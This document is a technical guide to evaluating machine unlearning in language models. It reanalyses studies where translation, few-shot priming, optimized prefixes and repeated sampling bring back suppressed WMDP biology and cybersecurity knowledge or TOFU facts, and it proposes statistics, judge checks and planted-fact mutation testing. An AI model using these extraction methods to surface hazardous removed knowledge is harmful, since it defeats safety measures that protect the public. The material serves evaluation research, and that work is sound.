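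The relative increases can be misleading, though. The largest, 1,750 percent, took Llama with LLMU from 1.0 to 17.8 percent on the cybersecurity questions. That is still below the guessing rate of 25 percent, and a score as low as 1 percent mostly means that the model gave no valid answer. Doshi and Stickland favored such models by tuning the unlearning until accuracy fell below 20 percent. The exception was Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, where they used a model other researchers had released.

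### Answer rate and accuracy

Doshi and Stickland give two figures for each model: its accuracy on all questions, where a missing answer counts as wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it actually answered. These are related by a simple equation:

accuracy on all questions = share answered × accuracy when answering

Dividing the first figure by the second therefore gives the share of questions that the model answered.

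On WMDP biology, the most effective change for Llama with LLMU raised accuracy across all questions from 0.030 to 0.374. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 0.594 to 0.486. The model therefore answered 5 percent of the questions before the change (0.030 / 0.594) and 77 percent after it (0.374 / 0.486), so the entire gain came from answering more often. The fall in accuracy on answered questions may be partly chance, since the model answered only about 64 of the 1,273 questions before the change.

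For Zephyr with RMU, accuracy on the same questions rose from 0.146 to 0.293, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 0.391 to 0.321. The model went from answering 37 percent of the questions to answering 91 percent. If its earlier answers stayed the same, its additional answers were right about 27 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The same calculation for Llama gives 48 percent. Zephyr's additional answers were therefore mostly guesses, but many of Llama's must have had some other basis.

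A model can score above chance without the removed knowledge. Doshi and Stickland ran a statistical test to confirm that the models' answers were not random, and with more than 1,100 answers, even Zephyr's 32.1 percent is too far above the 25 percent expected from guessing to be luck. But 25 percent is too low a baseline for WMDP. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on the WMDP biology topics. Two of these models scored 39.9 and 41.2 percent on the biology questions, compared with 52.8 percent for the same kind of model trained on unfiltered data. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and three larger models scored 50 to 55 percent when they saw the options without the question.

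Zephyr's 32.1 percent is therefore no evidence of retention. Llama's 48.6 percent is some evidence, but how much depends on the baseline. The original Llama model scored 71.0 percent, so with a baseline of 25 percent, the unlearned model kept (48.6 − 25) / (71.0 − 25) = 51 percent of the original's advantage. With a baseline of 40 percent, roughly what the filtered models scored, it kept 28 percent. The filtered models were smaller than Llama and trained on less data, so a Llama model without the knowledge might guess better than they did.

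Both gains came from translating the questions into Hindi, and the original models have no scores on the translated questions for comparison. A low score is also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. After brief further training on unrelated web text, the same Zephyr model scored 65.7 percent in English, close to the original's 66.3 percent. The knowledge was still in the weights, but none of the changed prompts had brought much of it out.

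Five-shot priming was the most effective change in five of the twelve combinations. All figures in the table are percentages, before and after priming.

| Model and method | Benchmark | Subject of the examples | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | General biology | High school physics | 7.4 → 25.9 | 16 → 48 | 47.2 → 53.5 |
| Llama, LLMU | General biology | College chemistry | 11.7 → 39.6 | 20 → 62 | 57.2 → 64.3 |
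| Llama, RMU | General biology | Jurisprudence | 13.6 → 37.6 | 40 → 89 | 34.2 → 42.4 |
| Llama, RMU | WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| Zephyr, RMU | WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 39.8 → 37.3 |

The shares for general biology are approximate because those accuracy figures are averages over ten subjects.

After priming, the models in the three general biology rows answered more questions and were more accurate on those they answered. Guessing can't easily explain this, since guesses would have pulled accuracy down toward 25 percent. The result for Llama with LLMU is especially strong evidence of retention, because its additional answers were right about 68 percent of the time, close to the original model's 69.6 percent. It can hardly have learned that much biology from five solved chemistry questions. On the two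 WMDP benchmarks, priming nearly doubled or more than doubled the share of questions answered, but accuracy on answered questions fell or hardly changed. Those two rows are weak evidence of retention, even though overall accuracy about doubled in both.

### A later study with a different result

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran many of the same tests on WMDP biology with eight unlearning methods. They scored the letter that the model wrote and, separately, whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, even if it would have written something else. The second method counts an answer for every question, so its score can't rise just because a model answers more often.

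One of the models was a Zephyr model with RMU, apparently the same one that Doshi and Stickland had used, since the results on unchanged questions are nearly identical. It answered 37 percent of the questions with a letter and was right on 39 percent of those. On the remaining questions, its most probable letter was correct 25.2 percent of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, so the invalid answers were not masking correct letters. Over all questions, the most probable letter was correct 30 percent of the time in English and 28 to 30 percent in Hindi translation. This supports the reanalysis above, in which the gain for this model came almost entirely from the higher answer rate.

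Five-shot priming recovered little in Jang and colleagues' study, which tested it mainly on RMU and another method called ELM. The choice of examples may be one reason. Jang and colleagues used WMDP biology questions that were not in the test, whereas Doshi and Stickland used examples from unrelated subjects. RMU disrupts the model's activations on text about the removed topic, so five more questions on that topic may strengthen the suppression. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of examples on the same model. The two studies also disagree less than their summaries suggest, since Doshi and Stickland's figures show almost no improvement in answer accuracy for RMU on WMDP biology.

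A different kind of primer, irrelevant text of a certain type, had a large effect on ELM. When Jang and colleagues placed it before the question, the score of the Zephyr model with ELM rose from about 30 percent to 57.3 percent, not far below the original model's 66.5 percent. A higher answer rate can't explain this increase, because the model already wrote a valid letter for about 90 percent of the questions, and the score based on the most probable letter rose by a similar amount. The text had nothing to do with biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. In the other ELM models they tested, the same text raised accuracy by 18 to 25 points.

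The other methods showed no comparable gain. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU, for example, removes knowledge more robustly, but the Zephyr model with RMU scored 65.7 percent after brief further training, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Each method probably suppresses knowledge in its own way, so a primer that works on one has no effect on another. A suite with only one primer could easily pass a model that still holds the facts.

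### When the prompt supplies the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that an evaluation can introduce the knowledge that the tester then reports finding. Even a perfectly unlearned model could then appear to have kept the forget set.

Their main example is an optimized prefix. A computer adjusts a string of tokens until it makes the model answer well, and the tester then puts that string before every question. In earlier work, researchers had optimized a 100-token prefix on fewer than ten sample questions, and an unlearned model then scored nearly 55 percent on WMDP biology. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to specify that many correct answers with the information that the prefix could hold:

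needed: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Identifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each token in the prefix is one of about 32,000 in the model's vocabulary, so it can carry about 15 bits. In principle, the prefix is therefore long enough to encode the answer to every question the model got right, so the 55 percent score alone isn't enough to tell whether the prefix restored suppressed knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

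This rough estimate of capacity doesn't show that the prefix contained the answers. The optimization used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the rest, and the model would also have to decode whatever the prefix encoded. But guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, so fewer than 1,430 bits would be enough.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test questions until it overfitted, largely memorizing them. They used seven of the questions to optimize a prefix on this fine-tuned copy. They then tested the model as it was before fine-tuning on the full set of questions. Its accuracy was 39.9 percent without the prefix and 53.8 percent with it.

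They take the increase as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set. The result at least calls for caution, because the prefix came from a model that had seen all the answers. But the model they tested had not unlearned anything, and it may have held more biology knowledge than its score of 39.9 percent suggests. The prefix could have made it better at choosing answer letters without supplying any answers. Optimizing another prefix on a copy that had never seen the test questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

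With such prefixes, accuracy depends heavily on the form of the answer. In another test, Feng and colleagues found that a prefix of this kind produced 53.9 percent accuracy when they scored the most probable letter, but only 26.3 percent when they checked the model's generated text. Someone who asks a question normally, without listing four options, might therefore get far fewer of the facts than the first score suggests.

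They propose two principles for evaluations. Minimal information injection means a test should add as little information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means the test should cover the ways people will use the model, including free-form questions. To make the first principle practical, they suggest testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add.

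Ordinary few-shot priming does well by this standard. The correct letters in Doshi and Stickland's five examples contain 5 × 2 = 10 bits, and they answer questions about other subjects. The rest is exam text that nobody adjusted to fit the test. Doshi and Stickland chose the best result from 42 changes (17 example subjects and 25 rewordings), which adds at most log₂ 42, or about 5.4 bits, far too few to convey the answers to hundreds of questions. This choice also lets chance inflate the score slightly, but a tester can correct for that by choosing the primer on half of the questions and reporting results on the other half.

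### Choosing a primer and checking it

The examples should come from subjects unrelated to the forget set, not from retained facts in the same dataset, because invented data often follows patterns. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100 to 500 of them. The model came out before TOFU, so it can't have seen these authors in its original training. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to patterns shared between authors. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format, but a few retained TOFU authors in a prompt could reveal some of the same patterns and make the removed facts easier to guess.

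A tester should also give the same primer to a retain-only model, because models without the removed knowledge can improve too. Adding the primer then becomes one more transformation in the relation for removal claims. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model and an unfiltered one on about 99,000 extra multiple-choice questions, after removing any that might teach the filtered topics. On the WMDP biology questions that are hardest to answer by elimination, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6 to 45.6 percent and the filtered one from 33.9 to 35.8 percent. A tester who saw only the filtered model's gain could have mistaken the effect of practice for recovered knowledge.

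Testers should also give the original model the primer, as they should every reworded question, because the examples may confuse even that model and make a leak hard to detect.

The prompt should also leave out the answer, which is harder with hints than with unrelated examples. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. They gave it either the first few lines of the first book or a general summary, to bring back details that the hint did not contain. The model then scored higher on "Familiarity", GPT-4's rating of how well the model's text fits the Harry Potter world, and the gap to the original model narrowed.

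This may well be retained knowledge, but a model that had never read the books could also write something that sounds familiar by using names and settings from the summary. A question with one specific answer, such as the name of a minor character's pet, is a better test if the hint doesn't include that name. Lynch and colleagues also asked trivia questions without a hint, and the unlearned model did about as well as the original. That is better evidence of retention than the primed Familiarity scores, because the prompt supplied so little.

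A program can search each prompt for the answer, its aliases and its translations. It will miss indirect clues, such as the river in the Ilva Renn example, so someone should also read the hints and judge whether they would help a person who didn't know the answer. Scoring needs the same check, because an answer that only repeats words from the prompt should not count as a leak. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* instructs its judge model to consider what the tested model itself contributed.

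A prompt that contains the answer can also test whether an unlearned model is still able to read about the removed topic. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models, which had not learned the material in training, did well when given the abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, did poorly even with the abstract. If an unlearned model fails such a question and a retain-only model passes, the unlearned model is avoiding the topic or has lost some ability to read about it. This result contradicts a claim that the unlearned model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, but it doesn't prove that the model still holds the fact.

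## Running the suite and reading the result

With 400 facts and 40 variants of each question, a tester gets 16,000 answers from each model. To reach a verdict, the tester must decide how many times to ask each question, whether each answer contains the fact, and how large a difference from the retain-only model counts as a leak.

### Scoring the answers

Every common scoring method can both miss leaks and report false ones.

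| Score | Misses a leak when | Reports a false leak when |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | The model would state the fact in other words | The reference sentence is easy to predict from the question |
| Word overlap with the reference answer | The answer is reworded or in another language | A wrong answer has the same sentence structure |
| Multiple choice | The model picks a wrong letter but explains the right answer, or avoids every option | The model guesses or rules out the other options |
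| Judge model | The fact comes with a lot of other text | A wrong answer sounds like the reference |

Probability is the most sensitive of these measures because it can reveal a fact that rarely appears in the model's answers. But many companies don't let outsiders see their models' probabilities, so testers often have to score the text of the answers instead.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong answer scoring highly on word overlap. The invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction. One model answered "fantasy" in a sentence otherwise similar to the reference and scored 0.8 out of 1. A measure of similarity in meaning gave this wrong answer 0.826 and a correct answer to another question 0.868. When the scores are this close, no threshold is likely to separate right from wrong answers reliably.

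Multiple-choice scores can hide both leaks and avoidance. On one WMDP question, a model unlearned with RMU picked the wrong option, but its explanation included part of the correct answer. A model unlearned with negative preference optimization scored 26 percent, about the guessing rate. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time. Without any options, it produced gibberish. Its score therefore reflected avoidance or damage, and was weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

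### Checking the judge model

A judge model can recognize a reworded answer, but testers need to check its decisions. Gupta and colleagues used a judge to score each answer to their adversarial English prompts from 0 to 1 for leakage, and they counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. Across 1,280 answers, the scores correlated with word overlap at 0.924. This is weak support for the judge, because word overlap is also high for wrong answers that resemble the reference. The two measures may agree partly because the judge scores those answers too high as well.

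One of the researchers also labeled ten answers by hand without seeing the scores. These labels matched the judge's decisions in seven cases.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Judge's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father was a florist and the mother a game developer | An architect and a journalist | 0.739 | False leak |
| The author is known for the African American genre | Computer programming | 0.213 | False leak |
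| The author identifies as LGBTQ+ | The correct answer, followed by a long disclaimer | 0.190 | Missed leak |

A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because no threshold classifies more than eight of the ten cases correctly. The highest score for an answer without a leak was 0.739, above five of the six real leaks. The researchers chose the ten cases to cover a range of behavior, so the audit doesn't provide an error rate for the judge. Scoring a retain-only model's answers to the same prompts would have shown how often the judge reports leaks from a model that never learned the facts.

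Newer judges can do much better. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how well models recall obscure facts, GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers into three categories and agreed with human annotators 90 to 93 percent of the time. For all four models tested, it overestimated how often the model recalled a fact completely by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, compared with the annotators.

Even an error of that size matters when leaks are rare. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in 2 percent of answers, a model that reveals none of 400 facts will appear to reveal about eight. A person should therefore read the answers the judge marks as leaks, and a random sample of the others to look for missed leaks. A tester can also try the judge on models known to hold or lack the facts, as the next section describes.

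### Why one answer is not enough

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Chatbots usually choose at random according to the probabilities instead. A higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and the top-p setting limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

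Greedy decoding can miss a low-probability fact that sampling sometimes reveals. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with negative preference optimization revealed 19 percent of TOFU's forget-set answers under greedy decoding. On the other 81 percent of questions, an average of 10.7 percent of sampled answers leaked. The overall leak rate hardly changed, at 20.5 percent, because sampling also produced more wrong answers to the questions that had leaked under greedy decoding. A tester who looked only at the overall rate would have missed the newly exposed facts.

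A single unlikely token can start a leak. In one example, the removed answer was a price of £45.50. Averaged over just two leaked samples, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of 0.18 after the pound sign. Once it had written the 4, it gave the 5 a probability of 0.64 and the later digits even higher probabilities.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples:

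leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is the score of one sampled answer, from 0 to 1. If every answer either leaks or doesn't, and each leaks with probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated guesses. A fact that leaks in one answer out of a hundred therefore has about a 47 percent chance of appearing at least once in 64 answers (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

In practice, p is unknown. A tester can draw n answers, count the number c that leak, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak:

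estimated leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 200 answers leak, the estimate for k = 64 is 54 percent. Setting p to the observed 1 percent in the simpler formula gives 47 percent, but this method underestimates on average because the curve flattens as p rises.

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of TOFU's 400 forget-set questions. They used a small model to check whether each answer implied the reference answer. The table shows the expected percentage of facts revealed at least once, with temperature and top-p both set to 1.

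| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 83.5 |
| Negative preference optimization | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| Retain-only model | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 60.2 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 4.1 |

They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the retain-only model's results support a narrower conclusion. That model was never trained on these facts, yet it appeared to reveal 62 percent of them in 128 attempts. Some of those answers must be lucky guesses and some may be scoring errors, both of which accumulate with more attempts. Negative preference optimization left 31 percent of the original model's advantage over the retain-only model with one sample and 47 percent with 128. GradDiff left about 80 percent in both cases. LoUK and BLUR-NPO revealed less than the retain-only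 model, so their rising scores are not evidence of a leak.

RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers and trains the model against those that reveal the removed facts. The resulting model revealed far less than a model never trained on those facts, which suggests that it avoids even plausible guesses. The model passes the relation for removal claims, but its low score doesn't show that the facts are gone.

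The same problem appears with news articles. Reisizadeh and colleagues print three examples from MUSE in which an unlearned model gave the removed answer in at least one of many samples. The retain-only model also did so in all three. One of the questions was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and both models gave 669.

The decoding settings also affect the result. On TOFU, raising the temperature to 1 made little difference when top-p stayed at 0.2, but raising top-p to 1 exposed many more facts even at a low temperature. Testers should use the settings that users will have, and if users can change those settings, add a run with temperature and top-p both at 1.

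### Comparing the worst cases

Asking a question in more ways raises the chance of a false alarm, just as sampling more answers does. Suppose each variant has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, whether from a lucky guess or a scoring error. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among 40 variants is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. A suite of 400 facts, none of which the model holds, would then report leaks for about 132 of them.

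Repeated sampling adds to this, because 64 answers to each of the 40 variants give every fact 2,560 chances to produce a false alarm. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent per answer, about 92 percent of clean facts would have at least one. As with repeated guesses, the actual figures will usually be lower, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

The tester should compare the unlearned model's worst case with the retain-only model's worst case, using the same variants, number of samples, settings and judge. Comparing it with the retain-only model's average would make almost any model appear to leak.

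Suppose the unlearned model reveals 121 of 400 facts in at least one variant, and the retain-only model reveals 58. The two models share 37 of these, so 84 facts appear only in the unlearned model's answers and 21 only in the retain-only model's. The difference is 63 facts, or 15.8 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary with a different selection of facts, is:

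√(84 + 21 − 63² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.024

The 95 percent confidence interval is about 11.0 to 20.5 points. It doesn't account for differences between training runs, which a second retain-only model can reveal.

### What zero leaks can show

If a tester finds no leaks in 400 independent facts, the true leak rate could still be above zero. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a result this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time:

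(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.75 percent

Dividing 3 by the number of facts gives a quick approximation of the bound. The bound covers leaks that the suite can detect in the larger set of facts from which the tester randomly drew the 400.

Asking 40 variants of a question about each of 400 facts gives 16,000 tests, but they aren't independent. If a model has lost a fact, it will probably fail on all 40 variants, so the later failures add little information. Treating every variant as independent would wrongly lower the upper bound to about 0.02 percent. The 400 facts may not be independent either. TOFU's largest forget set has 20 questions about each of 20 authors, and if unlearning succeeds or fails for a whole author at a time, the sample size is closer to 20 and the upper bound is about 14 percent.

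According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one-ninth as many independent answers. A simple remedy is to calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole facts, each with all its variants and answers. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for a fuller analysis using explicit statistical models, which can also estimate each question's difficulty.

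### Query budgets and new releases

Asking about 400 facts in 40 variants, with 64 samples each, takes roughly a million answers per model, or three million for all three. This may be practical for a small model. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 80,000 TOFU answers from a 1-billion-parameter model in about ten minutes, and scoring them took another half hour. For a large model behind a paid service, the tester will have to set a budget.

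The tester can store the answers from the original and retain-only models, so that testing another unlearned version takes a third of the queries. Dropping variants that the original model can't answer reduces the number of queries further without losing useful tests. The tester can also start with a few samples of each variant and draw more where a leak seems likely, as long as they apply the same procedure to the retain-only model. Mazhar and Galhotra suggest prioritizing routes that have leaked before or carry the most risk.

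The tester should repeat the tests at each model release, even if the unlearning method hasn't changed. Further training can bring knowledge back, as it did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The saved reference answers can also go out of date. If the new release was trained on articles that mention a removed fact, the retain-only model must be trained on the same articles.

### Keeping some transformations secret

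A developer who knows which transformations a tester will use can train the model to withstand them. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can work for a different problem. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name. The researchers trained a model on 20 programming requests that often led to invented packages, rewording each request repeatedly during training.

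After training with six rounds of rewording, 3.9 percent of the packages the model named for held-out requests did not exist. The rate was 12.7 percent after training on only the original requests, although another part of the paper gives 10.7 percent. Ten rounds of rewording produced a higher rate than six, at 6.3 percent.

The held-out requests were two rewordings of each of the 20 training requests. The result shows that the training worked for new wordings of familiar tasks, but not whether it would work for a different kind of change, such as translation. For package names, it is enough that the model stops producing them, but a claim that knowledge has been removed requires more evidence than that.

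A tester should therefore hold back whole kinds of transformation, not just some of the questions made with each kind. For example, the developer might know about the paraphrases and translations but not about a change of script. A NIST program from July 2026 offers a precedent by testing models on data their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

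Telling the developer which transformation exposed a leak helps them fix the model, but also lets them train on it. The tester can keep that transformation in the suite to check for the old fault, but needs a new hidden one for the next test.

### Checking for damage

A model that has lost the ability to answer questions will reveal few removed facts, so a tester also needs to check whether it retains harmless knowledge. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that can't be answered from information in the forget set, and that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

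They looked for holes in the unlearned model's adjacent and latent knowledge. To test adjacent knowledge, they had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. To test latent knowledge, they trained another model to search for questions on wider subjects that made the unlearned model fail. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge gave the lowest score, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish, next to accuracy on the general MMLU exam before and after unlearning.

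| Method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on retained text | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 |

The original models never received the lowest score on the adjacent questions. The RMU model, by contrast, could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences, and MMLU scores barely reflected such damage. The latent figures are not ordinary failure rates, because Ko and colleagues kept only questions the unlearned model had already failed badly. The adjacent questions are a fairer sample, since the researchers wrote them without using the unlearned models.

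Repairing the damage can bring back the removed knowledge. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on harmless questions it had failed. One version of this repair restored its answers on adjacent questions to about their original quality, but raised the share of harmful responses to forget-set prompts from 0 to 90 percent. Another version raised it to 10 percent. The repair questions were harmless, so much of the harmful knowledge was probably still in the weights. Repeating the unlearning with the failed questions added to the retain set kept harmful responses at zero, but the model failed new questions each time.

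The most useful control for a removal test is to apply the same transformations to retained facts close to the forget set. If the unlearned model also fails translated questions about those facts, its failure on the translated forget-set questions is weak evidence of removal.

### A sample report

No standard format exists for reporting such a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 draft for public comment, says consistent practices for AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The one-page example below uses invented results, including the 121 and 58 facts from the calculation above. The removed biographies are in Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

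| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model behaves as if it had never been trained on 400 withdrawn biographies. |
| Verdict | The claim fails. The model reveals 121 of 400 facts, and the retain-only model reveals 58. |
| Difference | 15.8 percentage points (95% interval 11.0 to 20.5). The tolerance, set before the test, was 5 points. |
| Facts | One from each biography. The original model reveals every fact in at least one variant. |
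| Questions | 40 variants per fact, with one sampled answer to each; temperature and top-p both 1. |
| Variation between training runs | A second retain-only model reveals 61 facts. |
| Scoring | A judge model. Two people checked 300 random answers and agreed with it on 291. |
| Damage | Accuracy on 300 related retained facts, over the same kinds of variants: original 91%, retain-only 90%, unlearned 84%. |
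| Sensitivity | The suite detected 17 of 20 planted leaks. |
| Not tested | Further training of the model; prompts optimized by computer. |

The second half of the page lists how many facts each kind of question revealed. It follows Mazhar and Galhotra's suggestion to rank failures by size, so the developer knows where to look first.

| Kind of question | Variants | Original | Retain-only | Unlearned | Excess over retain-only |
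|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic script (held back) | 5 | 352 | 9 | 61 | 52 |
| Translation | 10 | 322 | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Indirect question | 9 | 305 | 27 | 33 | 6 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 391 | 31 | 34 | 3 |
| Unrelated examples first | 5 | 384 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Source question | 1 | 376 | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Any of the 40 | 40 | 400 | 58 | 121 | 63 |

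## Testing the tests with planted knowledge

A tester measures the suite's sensitivity by hiding known facts in models and running the suite on them. In the sample report, the suite caught 17 of 20 planted leaks, a mutation score of 85 percent. This score matters most when the suite finds nothing in the real model, because a suite that misses many planted facts would probably miss real ones too.

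### Planting faults in a neural network

In an ordinary program, a tester plants a fault by changing one line. Language models are neural networks, which have no such line to change. In 2018, Ma and colleagues adapted mutation testing to neural networks and tried it on ones that classify small images, such as handwritten digits. They planted faults in the training data, for example by mislabeling some pictures, and in the training program, for example by removing a layer of the network. They also altered trained networks directly, which takes much less computation because it requires no new training.

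The usual mutation score didn't work well for these mutants. It counts a mutant as killed if the mutant gets any test input wrong that the original gets right. With a large set of test images, almost any change to a network causes at least one such error, so good and bad test sets both score close to 100 percent. Ma and colleagues instead counted the image classes, such as the ten digits, in which a test exposed an error in the mutant. They also discarded mutants with very high error rates, because they no longer resembled the original network.

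A mutant may also differ from the original because of randomness in training rather than the planted fault. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical rule that Jahangirova and Tonella developed for this problem. The tester trains the original and the mutant 20 times each, then compares the accuracy of the two groups on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and more than negligible in size.

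A tool called DeepCrime applies this rule to types of fault that real developers have made. When a fault can vary in strength, DeepCrime looks for the weakest version that the test set can detect. For example, it deletes 99 percent of the training data, and if the test set detects that, it tries 49.5 percent, and so on. If the test set detects the fault once 25 percent of the data is missing, and the training images would reveal it at 10 percent, the test set's score for this fault is (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.83.

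Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, found that the statistical rule is flawed because adding tests can undo a kill. If the original and the mutant do equally well on the added inputs, the difference in their average accuracy shrinks. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a test set of 800 images killed a mutant, but the same set with 100 more images did not.

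Kim and colleagues propose judging each input separately, using Fisher's exact test. In their example, 17 of 20 original networks classify an image correctly, compared with 11 of 20 mutants. This gives a p-value of 0.082, which is too high for the image to kill the mutant. If 18 of the original networks had been right, the p-value would have been 0.031, and the image would have killed the mutant. A test set that contains one such image kills the mutant, regardless of which other images it includes.

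The same calculation applies to leaks. If 3 of 20 clean models name a planted city and 9 of 20 mutants do, the p-value is again 0.082. A one-sided test gives 0.041, and the tester can use it because a leak can only make models name the city more often. But if a rule requires only one killing question, each added question raises the chance of a false alarm, just as asking about a fact in 40 ways does. A tester who uses this rule should require a lower p-value for each question and check the whole suite on clean models.

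### Is this really mutation testing?

*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* argues that much mutation testing for machine learning doesn't fit the classical idea, in which the tester changes the program and leaves the tests alone. The paper compares training to test-driven development, where a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until it passes them. The training algorithm is the programmer, the training data is the test suite, and the trained network is the program. Putting wrong labels into the training data therefore changes the tests. Only changes to the finished network clearly count as mutation testing, and some of those, such as duplicating a layer, are unrealistic because no training software would suddenly make them.

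This objection matters for unlearning because the obvious way to plant a fact is to add it to the training data. But it has less force here because the test suite is the set of questions that the tester asks the finished model, and those questions stay the same for every mutant. The training data is only used to produce the mutant. A tester could avoid the issue altogether by using a model-editing method, which inserts a fact by changing selected weights in a finished model.

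The paper's objections about realism are harder to answer. Classical mutation testing uses small faults partly because of the coupling effect, the assumption that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. According to the paper, nobody knows what counts as a simple or complex fault in a neural network, since repeating the training alone can change many weights.

The coupling effect could easily fail for hidden knowledge. Suppose a model learned a fact only in Finnish and then learned to refuse questions about it. Translating the question into Finnish would expose a fact hidden only by language, and putting unrelated worked examples before the question might expose one hidden only by a refusal. A suite that uses each transformation separately could detect both simple mutants but miss the combined one, which may give the fact only in reply to a Finnish question preceded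 by examples. It would therefore make sense to include some mutants that hide a fact in two ways.

### Hiding a known fact

The procedure below is a proposal, and no published study seems to have carried it out. The clean program is a retain-only model. To make a mutant, the tester adds a known fact to this model and hides it in a known way. The table again uses Ilva Renn's birthplace, Tartu, as the example fact.

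| Hiding place | How to make the mutant | What might reveal the fact |
|---|---|---|
| One language | Train the model on the fact only in Finnish | A Finnish translation of the question |
| Running text | Train it on a biography of Renn that mentions Tartu, but on no questions about Renn | A partial cue or a description |
| Trained refusal | Train it on the fact, then train it to answer "I don't know" to questions about Renn | Unrelated worked examples before the question |
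| Unlearning | Train it on the fact, then apply a method such as negative preference optimization | Depends on the method |

A mutant counts as detected if it breaks the relation for removal claims on at least one question. The tester applies the same rule to the real unlearned model, but knows the right verdict in advance only for the mutants.

Before testing the mutants, the tester should run the suite on a second retain-only model and remove any question on which that model breaks the relation. This corresponds to setting aside tests that the original program fails. Checking each mutant on retained facts can also help rule out general damage as the reason it survived.

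Some suitable models already exist. Skow and colleagues' 81 single-language models could serve as language mutants. Yang and Yeung's intact model, which only penalizes forget-set answers, is useful because it certainly still holds the facts.

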